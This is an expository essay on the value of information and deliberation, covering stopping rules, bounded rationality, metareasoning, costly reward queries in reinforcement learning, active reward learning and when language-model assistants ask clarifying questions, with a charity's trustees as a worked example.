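In 1984 Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz gave conditions under which a very small amount of information has zero marginal value. If a larger amount has value, that value must then grow at an increasing rate over some range. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains the intuition. When an agent has a finite number of sensible actions and clearly prefers one, evidence that barely changes its beliefs won't change its choice.

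After one consultation, the trustees have a favourite with an 80% chance of being right. If the next consultation is no more than 80% accurate, it is worth nothing by itself, because even a contrary result would give them no reason to switch. Above 80%, its value rises steadily, to 0.6 at 90% accuracy. An 80% accurate consultation provides far more than a tiny amount of information, but it is worthless for the same reason a tiny amount can be. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, point out that the Radner-Stiglitz theorem can fail at an exact tie, which is where the trustees began.

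Chade and Schlee also note that demand for information jumps as its price changes, because nobody buys a small quantity. Trustees who start 80% confident in one objective should buy nearly two consultations on average at a fee of 0.43, but none at 0.44. A charity that commissions one cheap survey may therefore be buying the worst amount of information.

Whitmeyer objects that the result depends on how one measures information. He measures it by how far the agent's beliefs can be expected to move, and lets the agent choose the most useful form of each amount. Marginal returns then never increase. The proof relies on the agent being able to replace a weak study with a small chance of an informative one. If someone picks the least useful form instead, small amounts are almost always worthless. Whitmeyer's point is a good reason to look for evidence that could change the decision, but trustees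 who can only buy whole consultations from a fixed list still face the jump.

Returns usually fall eventually. *The Law of Large Demand for Information* (Moscarini and Smith, 2002) shows that with a finite number of possible states and actions, the value of one more independent signal eventually falls exponentially. The charity's later gains also fall if we count consultations in pairs, from 0.576 to 0.276 and then 0.147. An agent can often still use the simple rule by treating several steps as one.

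The same trouble can arise when an agent splits its options. Suppose the infection programme has as many children as adults, and that early treatment is worth 9 for children and 3 for adults, while late treatment is worth 3 for children and 9 for adults. Separating early from late treatment leaves two options worth 6 each, and so does separating children from adults. Making both splits reveals an option worth 9. The first split gains 0 and the second gains 3, so trustees who checked only one split at a time would never make the first. London and Mohseni assume vanishing returns, but the rest of their model does not guarantee them.

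### What moves the stopping point

Larger stakes justify more refinement. Multiplying every payoff in the charity's table by ten has the same effect as cutting the consultation fee to a tenth. Stigler likewise expected buyers to search more for goods that take up more of their spending.

Reuse has much the same effect. If the trustees will make ten grants with the same payoffs and the same uncertainty about their objective, the first consultation is worth 18 instead of 1.8. At a fee of 0.2, they should now keep consulting until one answer leads by four, which takes 6.6 consultations on average instead of 2.9. A tenfold increase in use little more than doubles the refinement. This fits Moscarini and Smith's finding that when information is cheap, demand for it grows only logarithmically as its price falls.

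Later decisions count for less if they are far off or raise different questions. If the charity makes one grant a year and discounts the future at 10% a year, the ten grants count as about 6.8 grants made now, and the first consultation is worth 12.2. Stigler made a similar point about shoppers, who can rely on an old search only if the cheap dealers stay cheap. He found a rank correlation of 0.68 between coal bidders' prices in successive years. For Chevrolet dealers in Chicago it was 0.33 over six months, and for Ford dealers it was zero. A charity that expects to use its measure ten times should ask whether the tenth grant will still involve trading off life against health.

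Refining the measure is also worth more when the decision is hard to reverse. Suppose the trustees will learn the right objective halfway through the grant, whatever they do now. If they can then switch programmes without loss, a mistake loses 3 instead of 6, and the first consultation is worth 0.9, compared with 1.8 if the grant is irrevocable. But waiting can also do irreversible harm if patients die while the trustees consult.

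Delay is usually a reason to stop sooner. In Weitzman's model, a slower search or a higher interest rate lowers a box's reservation price. A month of waiting may reduce a large programme's benefit by the same percentage as a small one's, whereas a fixed fee becomes a smaller share of the benefit as the stakes rise. Suppose each month of waiting reduces the benefit by 3%, and each consultation takes a month. Holding two in succession, plus a third if they disagree, now nets 7.35, slightly less than the 7.37 from a single consultation. Holding the first two at the same time nets 7.59.

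The trustees gain little from learning which objective is right if the programmes would do about equally well under either. With payoffs of 6.1 and 5.9 for one programme and 5.9 and 6.1 for the other, even certainty about the objective would be worth only 0.1, less than the 0.2 fee for one consultation. The original programmes also had equal expected values, but only because large differences cancelled out, so information was valuable. Even with those programmes, the trustees should not start consulting if they are already 95% sure of one objective. Certainty would then be worth 0.3, but it would take three contrary consultations in a row, at a total fee of 0.6, to change their choice.

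### Unknown costs and unknown gains

London and Mohseni leave random costs to future work. Weitzman shows that his searcher can use average costs if the costs are independent of everything else. Randomness matters more when the cost of one study is informative about later ones. For example, if a study of patients' values runs over budget because the question is harder than expected, the next study will probably run over as well. Weitzman also leaves out the option of abandoning research partway through, which could make a risky study more attractive than its average cost suggests.

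The calculations for the charity also depend on its advisers erring independently. If the second adviser has read the same books as the first and always agrees, the trustees reach a lead of two and believe they are 94% likely to be right, but they are still only 80% likely to be. They have paid 0.4 in total, and the 0.2 for the second adviser gave them no new information.

A more basic problem is that the agent may not know how much it could gain from further refinement. Stigler admitted that a buyer in a wholly new market has no idea how widely prices vary, or therefore how much searching is rational. The buyer can learn this while searching, and Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, found that reservation prices still give the best strategy for a large class of learning rules. But the agent still needs some rule for learning from what it finds, and someone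 questioning their values for the first time may have little to base one on.

McCall showed that a job seeker who overestimates the wages on offer searches for longer than planned, and longer than is worthwhile, while one who underestimates them stops too soon or never looks. Trustees can make the same mistake about moral inquiry. If they think each consultation is 80% accurate when it is really 60%, and keep consulting until one answer leads by two, they will need 3.8 consultations on average instead of the 2.9 they planned. They expect to net 8.06 but will average 6.38, slightly less than if they had stopped after one consultation.

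## Can an agent with limited time work out how much refinement is worth?

To use the stopping rules for refinement, the charity's trustees have to estimate how accurate a consultation is, how delay affects patients and how the payoffs compare, which itself takes time. They could spend an afternoon on these estimates or hire someone to do them properly, but deciding which is worthwhile takes time too.

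### The regress

Economists met this problem when modelling people with limited powers of reasoning. In the usual approach, a person who can't easily find the best action instead picks the best method of deciding, weighing the effort of thinking against the quality of the choice. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, pointed out that this seems inconsistent, because if the best action is too hard to find, it is unclear why the best method should be any easier to find. Adding a choice among methods for choosing methods only raises the same difficulty again. Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, also emphasised the problem. As *Cognitive Economics* summarises the problem, working out how long to spend on a decision is almost always harder than making the decision.

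Moral uncertainty produces a similar regress. Suppose some trustees want to average the two objectives by probability, which values the infection programme at 6. Others want to play safe and count only a programme's worse score, which is 2. If the board is evenly split between these rules, it needs a rule for combining 6 and 2, and it can again either average or play safe. Averaging now gives 4 and playing safe gives 2. At the next level they give 3 and 2, then 2.5 and 2. The philosopher and economist Philip Trammell proved in 2018 that, under certain conditions, such a hierarchy converges on a definite value for each option. Here it converges on 2, the cautious rule's value. It would still do so, more slowly, if the board were 99% confident in averaging, which suggests that convergence alone is little reason to trust the result.

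Lipman's own solution starts with an agent who can take either $100 or a sum that is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent can see the number but can't tell whether it is prime, so Lipman treats the sum as an uncertain fact and adds ways of finding out, such as using a computer, to the agent's options. The agent may also be unsure whether the computer can do the job, which adds further options, such as buying a book of algorithms. Lipman proved that if this process goes on long enough, possibly beyond every finite level, it reaches a set of options that already includes every way of resolving uncertainty about those options. The agent then picks the option that looks best to it.

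Lipman describes the infinite sequence of levels as the modeller's work, not the agent's, and the theorem supports a way of doing economics. It is of little practical use to the trustees, because the option that looks best to an agent may be a poor one. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, adds that each higher level takes much more effort to solve and soon brings little benefit, so these enormous decision problems look less and less like the ones limited agents face.

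### Why an ideal reasoner never calculates

Lipman opens with a puzzle from the statistician Leonard Savage. According to expected utility theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π should work out the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for that cost without creating a paradox.

Schwarz, in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, reaches the even odder conclusion that an ideal reasoner never calculates anything. A traveller at a fork can go left, go right, or calculate which road has the higher expected utility and then take it. Calculating only delays the choice, so the traveller does better to take the road it would favour straight away. An ideally rational traveller can do this because they already know their own probabilities and utilities and everything that follows from them.

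To make sense of thinking, a theory has to drop the assumption that agents know all the logical consequences of what they know. Lipman (1999) does this in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* by letting the agent give some probability to logically impossible states of the world, such as one in which 91 is prime. Thinking then works like evidence and rules those states out. Lipman showed that probabilities and utilities can still describe the preferences of such agents. But Schwarz doubts that an agent whose probabilities are incoherent should be judged by whether it maximises expected utility. The doubt extends to Good's theorem on free information, because its proof relies on coherent probabilities.

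This affects some kinds of refinement more than others. An ideal reasoner could still learn from patient interviews, since it can't deduce what patients will say from what it already knows. But it would gain nothing from six months of debate about life and health if nobody brought any new facts. When MacAskill and colleagues estimated the value of moral philosophy to the head of a foundation, they treated the balance of argument as a signal she hadn't yet seen. That makes sense only because she hasn't worked out everything that follows from her beliefs.

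*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) presents a general model of this kind. The agent chooses an algorithm instead of an action, and its utility depends on both the result and the algorithm's complexity, such as its running time. In one example, a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits holds a secret number worth $1,000,000 to the agent. The agent has time to try about a million combinations, so its chance of success is about one in a million and the attempt is worth roughly 95 cents. The first 20 digits of the combination contain no information about the secret, so by the ordinary definition learning them has no value. But knowing them makes it feasible to open the safe, so they are worth almost the full million. Similarly, the trustees might pay for a good questionnaire about health and disability, which would contain no evidence about their objective but could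 make it much easier to work out.

### Weighing more thought against acting now

Computer scientists have mostly wanted a rule that a machine could use. They call reasoning about what and how much to reason *metareasoning*. In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz divided the value of a computation into the value of the decision it leads to and the loss from computing, especially from delay. A system should keep refining its answer as long as refinement adds more value to the decision than delay takes away.

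Suppose the trustees can commission a six-month study that would settle their objective for certain, hold a one-month consultation that is right 80% of the time, or act now. Before fees and any loss from delay, these options are worth 9, 7.8 and 6. If each month of waiting reduces the benefit by 1%, the study is best, at 8.47. At 3% a month, the consultation narrowly beats it, by 7.57 to 7.50. In an epidemic where the loss is 30% a month, acting at once is best. Horvitz described the same pattern for a patient in intensive care. A quicker method of reasoning replaces a slow, precise one when the patient's oxygen falls, and a stored rule of thumb replaces it when blood pressure collapses.

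Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, worked out how much refinement is worth in the case of a 75-year-old woman who suddenly has trouble breathing. A computer must recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. She may be hard to wean off a ventilator she didn't need, but delay could lead to cardiac arrest if she does need one. Ventilation is the better choice when the probability of respiratory failure exceeds a threshold. The computer used a network of 37 medical variables to find that probability exactly, and in one version this required solving 144 smaller problems at about 12 seconds each.

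Their algorithm gradually tightens upper and lower bounds on the probability. In a typical run the gap between them halved every 36 seconds, so after 72 seconds it was about 0.25. Suppose the bounds are then 0.4 and 0.65, and the threshold is 0.3. The computer should stop, because both bounds are above the threshold and further calculation could not change its recommendation. In general, it should stop when the *expected value of computation*, which is the expected improvement in the decision minus the loss from delay, is no longer positive. Horvitz and colleagues found in sample cases that the computer could often identify the best decision well before it had finished calculating the probability.

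Estimating this value also takes computation. Horvitz and colleagues reduced this by measuring in advance how quickly the bounds usually narrow, so that the computer has less to work out in an emergency. But Horvitz accepted that designers will often have to limit higher-level reasoning by experiment or guesswork, because otherwise the agent may face an infinite regress.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald simplified the estimate further. They defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's choice of action, minus the loss caused by the delay, and they assessed each computation as though the agent would act immediately afterwards. The agent then has to compare only the possible next computations, not every possible sequence of them. Like any rule that looks one step ahead, this can miss computations that are useful only in combination. Russell and Subramanian write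 in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that such techniques provide useful insights but that there is no reason to think them optimal.

### A ceiling on the whole regress

Horvitz and colleagues also defined the *expected value of perfect computation*, which is what an instant and complete calculation would be worth. It is the computational counterpart of the value of full knowledge. No real inquiry can do better than such a calculation, so this value is the most an agent could gain from refinement.

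The ceiling applies to all levels of the regress combined. Planning the consultations, or deciding how to plan them, can help the trustees only by leading them to a better programme. Full knowledge is worth 3 to them, so if the consultations and all the planning behind them take more than 3 in total, they should expect to end up worse off than if they had acted at once.

An agent can often estimate within a minute the most that refining its measure could be worth. This is no more than the chance that its current favourite is wrong, multiplied by the most it could lose by sticking with it. For example, trustees who are already 95% sure of their objective, and could lose at most 6 by keeping it, can gain no more than 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 from refinement. That justifies very little time in a meeting about how many consultations to hold.

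Lipman's agent can use the same method. Only about one in 1,150 numbers with 500 digits is prime. If someone picked the number at random, the agent should take the unknown sum, with roughly a one in 1,150 chance of losing $100. Finding out whether the number is prime is therefore worth at most about 9 cents, and the agent can work this out without knowing how to test for primes.

There is often less to gain at higher levels. Suppose the trustees think a month's delay is equally likely to take away 1% or 5% of the benefit. The consultation is then slightly better than the study, by 7.57 to 7.54. If they knew the true figure, they would commission the study at 1% and hold the consultation at 5%, and would expect 7.94. Knowing the figure is therefore worth 0.38, about an eighth of what it would be worth to know their objective. When two methods of inquiry are almost equally good, the choice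 between them matters little.

The ceiling assumes a fixed list of options, but refinement sometimes reveals a new one, such as early treatment, that gains the trustees more than 3. The ceiling also depends on the agent's current beliefs. If the head of the foundation had given the hens a 0.1% chance of mattering instead of 1%, certainty would have been worth a tenth as much to her. An agent that is wrongly certain of its objective will put the ceiling at zero, so it will never investigate.

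### Agents that don't have to work it out

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by having the designer solve the problem. An agent has *bounded optimality* if no other program its machine could run would do better, on average, in the situations the designer expects it to face. The agent runs the program and doesn't have to justify thinking for ten seconds instead of eleven, because the designer settled that by choosing the program.

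"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proves several results for simple agents such as a mail sorter, which has to read each address before the next letter arrives. Suppose an agent has three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If it has a deadline of 6 seconds, it should run only the 5-second procedure, the best one that finishes in time. If it has no deadline but each second reduces the decision's value by 0.05, it should run only the 7-second procedure, for a net value of 0.35.

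When the deadline is unknown, the agent can run the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, then four, then eight. Whenever the interruption comes, the longest program it has completed will have run for at least a quarter of the total time. With a machine four times as fast, the agent can therefore use this method to match a program designed for the actual deadline. Trustees who don't know when they will have to act could similarly reach a rough decision in a day, a better one over the next two days, and a still better one over the next four.

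The designer also has limited time, so part of the regress remains. But the designer's work applies to every letter the machine will ever sort, which justifies far more thought than any single letter would. Russell and Subramanian still expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for more complicated agents.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, conclude that an agent can never fully understand its own resources for deliberation. If it subtracts the cost of thinking from the value of each option, it has a new problem to solve, and solving that has a cost it hasn't counted. Their agent therefore doesn't try to count it. It looks for the best option until something interrupts it without warning, and then goes with what it has. To an observer, the agent appears to have maximised

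Σ P(x) × U(x) − (1/α) × Σ P(x) × log [P(x) / Q(x)].

Here U(x) is the value of option x, Q(x) is the probability that the agent would choose x before thinking, and P(x) is the probability afterwards. The second sum grows as thinking moves the agent further from its initial inclinations, and α is larger for agents with more capacity to think. If the trustees are initially as likely to choose one programme as the other, and one is better by 3.6, they will choose the better one 59% of the time when α is 0.1 and 86% of the time when it is 0.5. This describes a limited agent neatly, but an agent that can set α for itself has to decide how hard to think, which restarts the regress.

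An agent can also learn from experience when to think. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained agents on Atari video games and subtracted a small penalty from the score for each decision. A standard agent makes 12 decisions per second, but theirs could repeat an action for up to eight times as long before deciding again. Their agent averaged 3.6 decisions per second, and its rate varied between games and from moment to moment. It beat the standard agent on 75% of the 46 games they compared, with a largest gain of 487% and a largest loss of 30%.

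Orenstein and colleagues trained both agents for 40 million decisions, so the agent that decided less often saw more of the game, which could account for some of the improvement. They doubt this explanation, because the games with the largest savings weren't necessarily the ones where performance improved. Either way, the agent learned to save effort without explicitly calculating what its metareasoning was worth. But the designers had to choose the charge, which they based on how many points a fully trained standard agent earned per decision.

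### When the uncertain quantity is the objective

Most of these methods take the objective as given. Horvitz's comparison of further thought with immediate action still works for an uncertain objective if the agent can treat the objective as an unknown fact and put the candidate objectives on a common scale. The agent can find a ceiling on the value of refinement without knowing the exact scale. Full knowledge was still worth 3 to the trustees when they multiplied the stakes in good health by five, and no other multiplier would make it worth more. If a unit of good health mattered less than a unit of life, they would choose the infection programme and have an even chance of losing 6 of the less important units, so full knowledge would be worth less than 3.

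Halpern and Pass acknowledge that calculating probabilities and utilities also takes effort. They suggest that an agent could start with a set of possible utilities and narrow it down, but the agent would then need a new definition of the best choice. One possible definition is the option with the best worst case, which for the charity is the pain programme. A trustee may see no reason to be so cautious, and the board would then have to choose between rules again.

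In Russell and Subramanian's framework, the utility function is external to the agent, and the designer uses it to compare programs. This suits a charity whose founders left clear instructions, or an AI system whose designers can recognise good results. It is less helpful to trustees who have to set the standard themselves. They can still stop whenever they are interrupted, and they can still use the doubling schedule. But the schedule's guarantee depends on the agent being able to tell which of its answers is best, and these trustees can only presume that a longer inquiry has produced a better one.

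Learning from experience may be the least reliable method, because it needs feedback from the right measure. An Atari game provides that feedback because the score is the objective. But suppose a charity used the years of life it reported to learn how much to deliberate. Even if good health was what mattered, each meeting about its goals would reduce that figure, as would a switch to the pain programme, so the charity would learn to stop holding the meetings.

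## How do learning systems decide when to pay for information about their reward?

An agent that plays Atari games sees its score automatically, but in many settings someone has to work to produce the reward. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe a medical trial of two cheap treatments in which it costs £5,000 to have doctors evaluate each additional patient. After 200 patients, the treatments look almost equally good. At some point another evaluation is no longer worth £5,000, but standard learning algorithms cannot work out when.

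Those algorithms come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring high reward. Normally the program sees the reward for everything it does. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020, work dating from 2016), Krueger, Evans and colleagues study an agent that still earns a reward at every step but sees it only if it pays a query cost, c. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, including the rewards it never saw, minus its total query costs.

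### Two arms and a price

The simplest version is a *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly pulls one of several arms. Suppose the agent knows that one arm gives a reward of 0.5 on every pull. The other arm either always gives 1, with probability 0.4, or always gives 0. The unknown arm averages 0.4 per pull, so an agent that never checks which kind it is should always pull the known arm, for a total reward of 0.5n over n pulls.

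The agent could instead pull the unknown arm first and pay to see the result. If the arm pays 1, the agent keeps pulling it and collects n. If it pays 0, the agent has wasted one pull and collects 0.5(n − 1) from the known arm. On average it gets

0.4n + 0.6 × 0.5(n − 1) = 0.7n − 0.3,

which is 0.2n − 0.3 more than it would get without looking, before the query cost. That is 1.7 for ten pulls and 0.1 for two. At a query cost of 0.5, the agent should look if it has ten pulls and shouldn't if it has two. The break-even point is four.

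If the agent pulls the unknown arm without querying its reward, it loses 0.1 on average and learns nothing, so it should try an arm it thinks is worse only if it will also query the reward. It should also query early. If it waits until the eighth of ten pulls, it has three left, and querying gains only 0.3. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the best strategy in a bandit is to query for some number of steps and then never again, because an agent that skips a query has the same information as before and less time to use it.

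One look is enough in this example, but real rewards are usually noisy. Suppose the unknown arm has a 0.2 probability of being good, which means it gives a reward of 1 on 80% of pulls. Otherwise it is bad and gives a reward of 1 on only 20% of pulls. A single look is worth nothing, because even if it shows a reward, the agent's estimate of the arm's average rises only from 0.32 to 0.5, which is no better than the known arm. A second reward would raise the estimate to 0.68. Over 100 pulls, an agent that looks once, and looks again if it sees a reward, gains about 2.6 before query costs and takes 1.32 looks on average. An agent that values one look at a time never takes the first. The charity's trustees had the same problem with their second consultation, and Krueger and colleagues reject greedy rules for this reason.

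### Rules of thumb for an intractable problem

To calculate the exact value of observing a reward, the agent has to consider everything it might observe afterwards. If every reward is either 0 or 1, its belief about an arm depends on how many 0s and how many 1s it has observed from that arm. With K arms and n pulls, the number of possible beliefs therefore grows in proportion to n²ᴷ. For six arms and 10,000 pulls, the size of one of Krueger and colleagues' experiments, there are on the order of 10⁴⁸ possible beliefs.

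The usual shortcuts for exploration don't help with this decision. Many algorithms are *optimistic*, meaning they assume poorly understood actions yield high rewards and plan accordingly. But an agent that plans as though its assumptions were true has no reason to give up reward to check them. *Thompson sampling* fails for the same reason, because the agent draws one possible reward function at random from its beliefs and plans as if it were correct. An agent that learns purely by trial and error finds that acting and looking at the reward always scores c less than acting without looking, so it learns not to look.

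Krueger and colleagues' own rule for bandits is the *mind-changing cost heuristic*. The agent estimates how many looks in a row it would take for the second-best arm to catch up with the best, and multiplies that number by c. It also estimates the average reward it would lose by committing to its favourite now. It looks only if the first figure is below the second, scaled by a factor the designer chooses. By the same reasoning, the trustees shouldn't start consulting when they are already 95% sure of one objective.

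In tests with 10,000 pulls and query costs of 2 and 50, the heuristic came close to the best alternative but never beat it, though it was more robust to changes in the query cost. Two of the three alternatives did not take the query cost into account and sometimes performed badly as a result.

The cost of queries also limits what any strategy can achieve. *Regret* is the reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best arm, plus whatever it pays for queries. Worst-case regret grows like the square root of n in an ordinary bandit, but like n to the power of two-thirds when the agent pays for queries. When two arms are nearly equal, an ordinary agent loses almost nothing by trying the worse one, but a paying agent loses c on every query, however small the difference. *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves that if a strategy eventually does well on every bandit problem,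 its regret must grow faster than the logarithm of n whenever queries have any cost.

When actions also lead from one situation to another, an agent can save money by not asking about the reward for situations it can't avoid. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so learning the reward for being there wouldn't change how the agent plays. Similarly, the charity would waste money by finding out how much patients dislike a registration form that both programmes require.

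Krueger and colleagues tried two approaches to this larger problem. In the first, the agent simulates worlds that fit its beliefs, tests rules of the form "pay on the first N visits", and adopts the N that does best. In the second, it estimates how much better it would do if it knew one particular reward, and sets the number of paid looks at

N = k × (episodes left) × (value of knowing that reward) / c,

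where k is a setting for how eager it is to ask. The second approach won in a corridor that ended in a fork, because the agent didn't pay for looks in the corridor. The first won in a ten-state chain and a small grid. In the chain, agents using the second approach earned more reward but spent the difference, and more, on queries. When queries there were expensive, an agent that never asked did remarkably well. Krueger and colleagues present all this as preliminary.

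### Planning queries by tree search

Schulze and Evans wanted a method that would approach the best possible strategy given enough computation. Their program, BAMCP++, simulates many possible futures before each decision. In each simulation, it draws a world from its current beliefs, then chooses at each step which action to take and whether to observe the reward. It then makes the choice that did best on average across the simulations.

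An earlier algorithm of this type rarely paid for information about its reward. Such information is useful only if the agent acts on it, but after the first few steps of a simulation, the simulated agent acted more or less at random. The information therefore appeared worthless, so the real agent didn't request it and never learned enough to improve its simulations. Schulze and Evans solved this problem by letting the simulated agent learn during each simulation.

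With a query cost of 0.5 and 200,000 simulations per decision, BAMCP++ came close to the best achievable result in runs of more than 15 pulls on a bandit whose arms gave a reward 80% and 20% of the time. It did worse in runs of 12 pulls, where an ideal agent would still query the reward. At that length, querying was worthwhile only if the agent made no mistakes afterwards, and most of the simulated futures contained mistakes.

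They also compared it with the mind-changing heuristic and a rule that pays on the first N visits to each option. The table gives average total reward after query costs. In the fork tests, an agent could earn at most 30 or 50, depending on the number of episodes.

| Test | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing heuristic | First N visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random environments | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Fork at the end, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.6 |
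| Fork at the end, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Fork at the start, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Fork at the start, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

The crude rule did better than BAMCP++ on the longer tests. It wastes queries on situations that don't matter, but over 50 episodes the agent has more time to make up for this. BAMCP++ had to plan over as many as 250 steps with the same number of simulations. Schulze and Evans add that the tests suited the crude rule, because all the rewards were about equally noisy and one value of N worked everywhere. The environments were tiny and the results are now mostly of historical interest, but they show that planning queries carefully can work worse than following a crude rule if the planner has too little computation.

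### Which question to ask

An agent that has decided to pay still has to choose a question. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program watches an expert and works out what reward function would explain the expert's behaviour. In the active version, the program chooses the situations in which it wants a demonstration. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give two rules for choosing. The first picks the starting situation s₀ with the highest value of

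Reward-EIG(s₀) = I(τ; r | s₀, D),

where τ is the demonstration the expert would give, r is the reward function and D is the set of demonstrations so far. I stands for *mutual information*, which is how much seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another on average, often measured in bits. The second rule uses

PAC-EIG(s₀) = I(τ; E | s₀, D).

Here E omits most information about the reward. For each situation and each alternative action, it records only whether the alternative is no better than what the program would currently do, slightly better, or better by more than a set margin. "PAC" stands for *probably approximately correct*, meaning the program's behaviour is very likely to be nearly as good as the best possible.

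The rules differ when a reward is uncertain but the best action is already clear. Bajgar and colleagues describe two situations. In one, the first action has a reward of either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the second has a reward of 1. In the other, each of two actions has a reward that is 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. Suppose the program can query one reward directly. Asking whether the first action's reward is 5 or 7 removes a full bit of uncertainty, more than any other query would, but the program will take that action whatever the answer, so the query doesn't help. Querying an action in the other situation removes only 0.47 bits, but there is a 10% chance that the program will learn the reward is 2 and switch to the other action, which raises the expected reward from 2.9 to 2.99.

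Bajgar and colleagues used this example to criticize an older rule. Reward-EIG avoids the problem when the program learns from demonstrations. The expert almost always takes the first action whether its reward is 5 or 7, so a demonstration reveals almost nothing. But if the possible rewards were 1.1 and 3, an expert as reliable as the one in their example would take the first action 55% of the time when its reward is 1.1 and 98% of the time when it is 3. A demonstration would then provide 0.22 bits of information, compared with 0.09 in the other situation, so Reward-EIG would query the situation where the best action is already known.

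Some rules do much worse. One earlier method requested a demonstration wherever the expert's next action was hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on a grid with a "jail" square that nobody can leave. All actions are equivalent there, so the expert acts at random, and more demonstrations don't make its actions easier to predict. The method selected the jail for every demonstration and learned nothing useful. Both new rules found the best policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

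PAC-EIG doesn't quite measure improvement either, because it counts mistakes equally whether the program will face the situation rarely or constantly. A variant weights each situation by how often the program is likely to be in it. On a 10-by-10 grid with only two starting points, this variant had eliminated regret by the 50th query, while plain PAC-EIG did about as well as Reward-EIG. On a smaller grid where the program could start anywhere, the rules performed about equally. Distinguishing useful information from other information seems to matter most when much of the environment is irrelevant to the program.

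The size of a question matters too. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of this research, compared whole demonstrations, which averaged 8.8 steps, with questions about a single step. One demonstration taught the program more than one single-step answer did, but the same number of well-chosen single-step answers as there were steps in a demonstration taught it at least as much, and usually more. The better choice also depends on how much effort each kind of answer takes the expert, since a driver might find it easier to drive for a minute than to label nine unrelated snapshots.

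### When the learner misjudges its own uncertainty

All these rules need an estimate of how uncertain the program is, which is manageable on a small grid but difficult for a neural network. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) tested two fast methods on 100 random grids. Each method gave a range for every reward that should have contained the true value 90% of the time. The ranges from the paper's own method, QVIRL, contained it 90% of the time, compared with 52% for an older method, AVRIL.

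Because of that overconfidence, the AVRIL learner stopped improving after about ten of the 30 queries it was allowed. Its overconfidence didn't stop it from asking more questions, because it had a fixed number of queries to use. With the same limit, QVIRL did nearly as well as a slow method used as a reference. QVIRL also did substantially better than random questioning in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task.

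Chatbots and robots more often learn from comparisons. A person sees two responses or two short clips and says which is better, which conveys at most one bit. A common way to choose the pair, *InfoGain*, maximises

H(y | Q) − average over models of H(y | model, Q).

A question's value in bits is the agent's overall uncertainty about the answer minus the average uncertainty that would remain if it knew which of its candidate reward models was correct. The value is high when the models make confident predictions that disagree. If one model gives a 90% chance that a person will prefer the left of two clips and an equally plausible model gives 10%, the question is worth 0.53 bits. If both give 50%, it is worth nothing, because the answer wouldn't help the agent choose between them.

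InfoGain requires many candidate models, and training each one separately is slow. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) instead track uncertainty in about 200 directions within a network's parameters and update that uncertainty after each answer without retraining on earlier answers. With 60 questions on each of 12 simulated control tasks, their method predicted preferences at least as well as four alternatives. It ran about five times faster than training five separate networks and more than 40 times faster than the slowest alternative.

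When Zhou and Biyik trained agents on the learned rewards, the agents performed about equally well whichever method had chosen the questions. Most of the answers also came from simulated people, which were formulas that compared the true scores of two clips with some random error. When the answers came from a crowd of real people, none of the methods predicted them well, because people in a crowd want different things and the method fits a single reward function.

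### Assistants that ask when it is worth it

A language-model assistant faces the same choice when someone asks it to book a flight without mentioning a budget. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the assistant estimates the value of information for each question it might ask, subtracts a cost c for asking, and asks the best question if the result is positive. Otherwise it acts. The language model itself supplies the probabilities for what the user wants and how the user would answer.

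This makes the assistant sensitive to stakes. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, naming the right animal in a guessing game is worth 1 and making the right medical diagnosis is worth 10. If a question would raise the chance of being right from 60% to 80%, it is worth 0.2 in the game and 2 in the diagnosis. If the penalty for asking is 0.5, the assistant should ask only about the diagnosis. An assistant that asked whenever its confidence fell below 70% would ask about both. Across four kinds of task with various penalties for asking, Dong and colleagues' rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives by hand.

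*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that an assistant can sometimes act first and let the user correct it. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure which of two files a user wants. The right file is worth 1 to the user, and having to answer a question reduces that value by 0.1, so asking first gives 0.9. If having to make a correction reduces the value by 0.2, sending the likelier file gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94 on average, so the assistant should just send it. If a correction reduces the value by 0.5, sending the file gives only 0.85 on average, so the assistant should ask.

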